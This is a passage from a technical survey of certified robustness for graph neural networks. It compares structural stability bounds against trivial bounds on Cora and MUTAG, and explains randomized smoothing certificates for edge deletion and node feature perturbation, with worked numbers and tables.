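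A worst-case bound does not use $K$ and assumes the most harmful input of a given length. For the same two edges and an input of length 1, the worst squared change is 2. An average input of that length, with uncorrelated values spread over 1,000 nodes, gives 0.004, so averaging over the features can make the estimate much less pessimistic.

Much of this advantage disappears in deeper networks. For $L$ layers, the bound is proportional to

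$$(L-1)\,\|E\|_{\text{op}}^2\operatorname{tr}(K)+\operatorname{tr}(EKE^\top)$$

where the operator norm $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ is the most that $E$ can stretch any vector. Only the last term takes account of how the features correlate, and the other $L-1$ use the worst case again.

Zhang and colleagues also changed 1,000 edges in Cora, adding some and deleting others, and ran frozen models on the changed graph. The table gives means over ten trained models for a simplified GIN.

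| How they chose the changes | Size of output change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | – | 74.9% |
| At random | 974 | 71.8% |
| To maximise the worst-case bound | 16,901 | 73.8% |
| To maximise the expected change | 43,565 | 56.7% |

Changes chosen to maximise the worst-case bound moved the output 17 times as far as random changes did, but reduced accuracy less. A small stability bound is reassuring, but a large output change is a poor predictor of how many predicted classes will change.

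### Does the bound beat a trivial one?

For fixed weights and features, the outputs of a network over all graphs with a given maximum degree lie within some limited distance of each other. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, call a stability bound informative only if it is smaller than a bound on that distance, which anyone could state without knowing what changed. For a GIN without bias terms and with equal layers, the two bounds are

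$$\text{stability: } \delta\,L\,\lambda^L q^{L-1}\|X\|_F \qquad\qquad \text{trivial: } 2\,\lambda^L q^L\|X\|_F$$

Here $\delta=\|A-A'\|_{\text{op}}$ is the operator norm of the perturbation, $q$ is one plus the maximum degree (with $\epsilon=0$), and $\lambda$ limits how much each layer's MLP can amplify its input. $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared feature values. Dividing one bound by the other leaves $\delta L/(2q)$, so the stability bound is informative exactly when

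$$\delta<\frac{2q}{L}$$

The weights and features cancel out, so a tester can check the condition from the graph alone. Cora has a maximum degree of 168, so $q=169$. Deleting 10 percent of its edges at random gave an average $\delta$ of 4.23. With four layers the limit is $2\cdot169/4=84.5$, so the bound passes. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules, no atom has more than three neighbours, so $q=4$. The same deletion rate gave $\delta=1.27$. The bound passes with four layers, where the limit is 2, but fails with eight, where the limit is 1.

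| 10% of edges deleted | $\delta$ | Ratio, 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | First depth that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 4.23 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 80 |
| Cora, adversarial | 3.77 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 90 |
| Cora, within dense cores | 9.20 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 37 |
| MUTAG, random | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 7 |
| MUTAG, adversarial | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 6 |
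| MUTAG, within dense cores | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 6 |

On Cora, adversarial deletion had a smaller norm than random deletion, although an algorithm chose the adversarial deletions to damage predictions. The norm mostly reflects how concentrated the deletions are. It is 1 if no two deleted edges share a node, and $\sqrt{k}$ if $k$ of them meet at one node and the rest are scattered. Random deletion at 10 percent removes about 17 edges from Cora's largest hub, which alone would give a norm of $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$, close to the measured 4.23. An attacker who wants to flip many predictions has little reason to delete edges from that hub.

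Passing this test means little for edge deletion, because a two-layer network passes even if every edge is deleted. The condition for two layers is $\delta<q$, and $\delta$ cannot exceed the maximum degree, $q-1$, because the deleted edges are part of the original graph. The bound on Cora is also large, allowing the output to move by 1,430 times $\|X\|_F$ with two layers and $\lambda=1$. It is smaller than the trivial bound of about 57,100 times $\|X\|_F$ only because one hub makes the trivial bound so loose. Gany and colleagues point out that an informative bound need not be tight. Their theorem also excludes normalisation layers, which GIN software often includes.

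Gany and colleagues' bound for GAT never passes, for any network depth or number of changed edges. The proof assumes that a node's attention shifts as much as possible whenever one of its edges changes, however little attention that neighbour received. The failure is due to this weakness in the proof and does not show that GAT is fragile. As a first step towards a better bound, they prove that, if the representations stay the same, deleting neighbours shifts exactly the share of attention those neighbours held. Losing a neighbour with a weight of 0.1 therefore shifts a tenth of the attention, whereas the current bound allows for all of it. They have not yet extended this result to a bound for a whole network.

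### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce a certificate for edge deletion without analysing the network. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) was the first paper to apply it to GNNs.

1. Make many copies of the graph and delete each edge in each copy with probability $\pi$.
2. Run the trained model, called the base classifier, on every copy.
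3. For each node, take the class that wins the most votes. This is the prediction of the smoothed classifier.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit $s$ for that class's share of the votes.
5. Work out the lowest share the class could have if $r$ edges were missing from the original graph. If it is above one half, the prediction is certified for $r$ deletions.

The last step has a short derivation when the copies only lose edges. Suppose $r$ particular edges fail. Smoothing the intact graph deletes those same $r$ edges by chance with probability $\pi^r$, and the copies where this happens look just like copies of the damaged graph. Votes for other classes make up at most $1-s$ of all votes on the intact graph. Even if every one of them fell on those copies, their share on the damaged graph could not exceed $(1-s)/\pi^r$. The majority is therefore safe if

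$$\frac{1-s}{\pi^{\,r}}<\frac12$$

With $\pi=0.6$ and $s=0.99$, the left side is 0.36 for seven deletions and 0.60 for eight, so the certificate covers seven, wherever they occur.

| Certified deletions | $\pi=0.3$ | $\pi=0.6$ | $\pi=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Vote share 0.99 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| Vote share 0.999 | 5 | 12 | 27 |

Heavier smoothing certifies more deletions for the same vote share, but it makes the copies harder to classify, so the vote share tends to fall.

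The same method covers words deleted from word lists. Bojchevski and colleagues also let the copies gain edges or words, at a separate rate. Earlier methods flipped ones and zeros at the same rate, which adds too many random edges to a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, a version of the Cora network with 2,810 papers, nodes have six edges on average, and flipping 1 percent of the cells in $A$ would add about 28 random edges per node. The table gives the average number of changed words that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN.

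| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to words. GAT had the best certificates for words and APPNP for edges, but Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models was really robust. They used a million copies of the graph to estimate the vote shares, and each certificate holds with 99 percent confidence.

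### Certifying whole nodes

In message-interception smoothing, the copies lose random edges and the features of random nodes, as described earlier. Scholten and colleagues use it to certify a prediction when up to $\rho$ nodes have their features changed in any way, which includes masking all of them. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that a message from at least one of those nodes still reaches the target node. The changed features can affect only the copies where this happens, so no class can gain or lose more than a share $\Delta$ of the votes. The prediction is safe if the leading class stays ahead of the second after losing $\Delta$ while the second gains $\Delta$:

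$$s_1-s_2>2\Delta$$

If the smoothing masks nodes with probability $p_a$ and deletes no edges, $\Delta=1-p_a^{\,\rho}$. At $p_a=0.85$, certifying robustness to one perturbed node requires a lead of 30 percentage points, and certifying robustness to four requires 96. Certifying robustness to five is impossible because the required lead exceeds 100 points. Scholten and colleagues report the same maximum of four in their experiments on Cora-ML.

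Deleting edges as well gives better guarantees for distant nodes. With $p_a=0.794$ and an edge-deletion rate of 0.31, a message arrives with probability 0.14 from a direct neighbour and 0.10 from a node two edges away along a single path. The required lead is therefore 28 points for the neighbour and 20 for the more distant node. On Cora-ML, the method needed about 2,000 copies and 17 seconds, while the earlier method needed a million copies and up to 25 minutes. Scholten and colleagues suspect that their method needs fewer copies because the number of nodes it can certify has a fixed maximum, however decisive the vote.

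The certificate requires a known graph and does not cover unknown edge deletions. Scholten and colleagues note that deleting edges may help against altered features, since fewer messages get through. When inputs are missing, however, the damage consists of lost messages.

### Why the original model is not covered

A certificate from smoothing applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the base classifier. Suppose a node's prediction depends on 20 edges, and the base classifier predicts class B when one particular edge is missing and the other 19 are present, and class A otherwise. With $\pi=0.6$, the pattern that gives class B occurs in about one copy in 60 million. The vote for A is practically unanimous and the certificate is strong, but deleting that one edge changes the base classifier's prediction.

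An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which requires running the model thousands of times for each set of predictions. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on complete data may also differ from the original model's. Some certificates apply directly to an unsmoothed model, but Bojchevski and colleagues describe those available in 2020 as limited to a few architectures, such as GCN and a close relative of APPNP.

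Most published certificates don't use a model trained on clean data. Both smoothing studies trained their base classifiers with random damage, and Scholten and colleagues learned the placeholder for masked nodes during training. The mathematics would hold for a frozen model trained on the clean graph, but the votes would probably be more divided and the certified numbers smaller. Bojchevski and colleagues certified fewer nodes when they trained without the random damage.

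### Certified counts and removal rates

Only deletions near a node can affect its prediction, so a certificate for seven deletions, as in the worked example, can be useful even though deleting half the edges of Cora-ML removes about 3,990. In a two-layer model that averages neighbours, a node with six neighbours, each with five others, depends on 36 edges. If each edge fails with probability 0.1, the chance that at most seven of the 36 are missing is 98 percent, so the certificate is useful against mild random failures. At a rate of 0.5, in the middle of a typical sweep, the chance is 0.02 percent and the certificate is almost useless.

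The gap is wider for words. The same node depends on 37 papers, including its own, with about 51 words each. The highest average in the table of certified words, 18.66, is about 1 percent of all the words in those papers. Random masking rarely hides exactly the words that matter most, but the certificate must cover that case.
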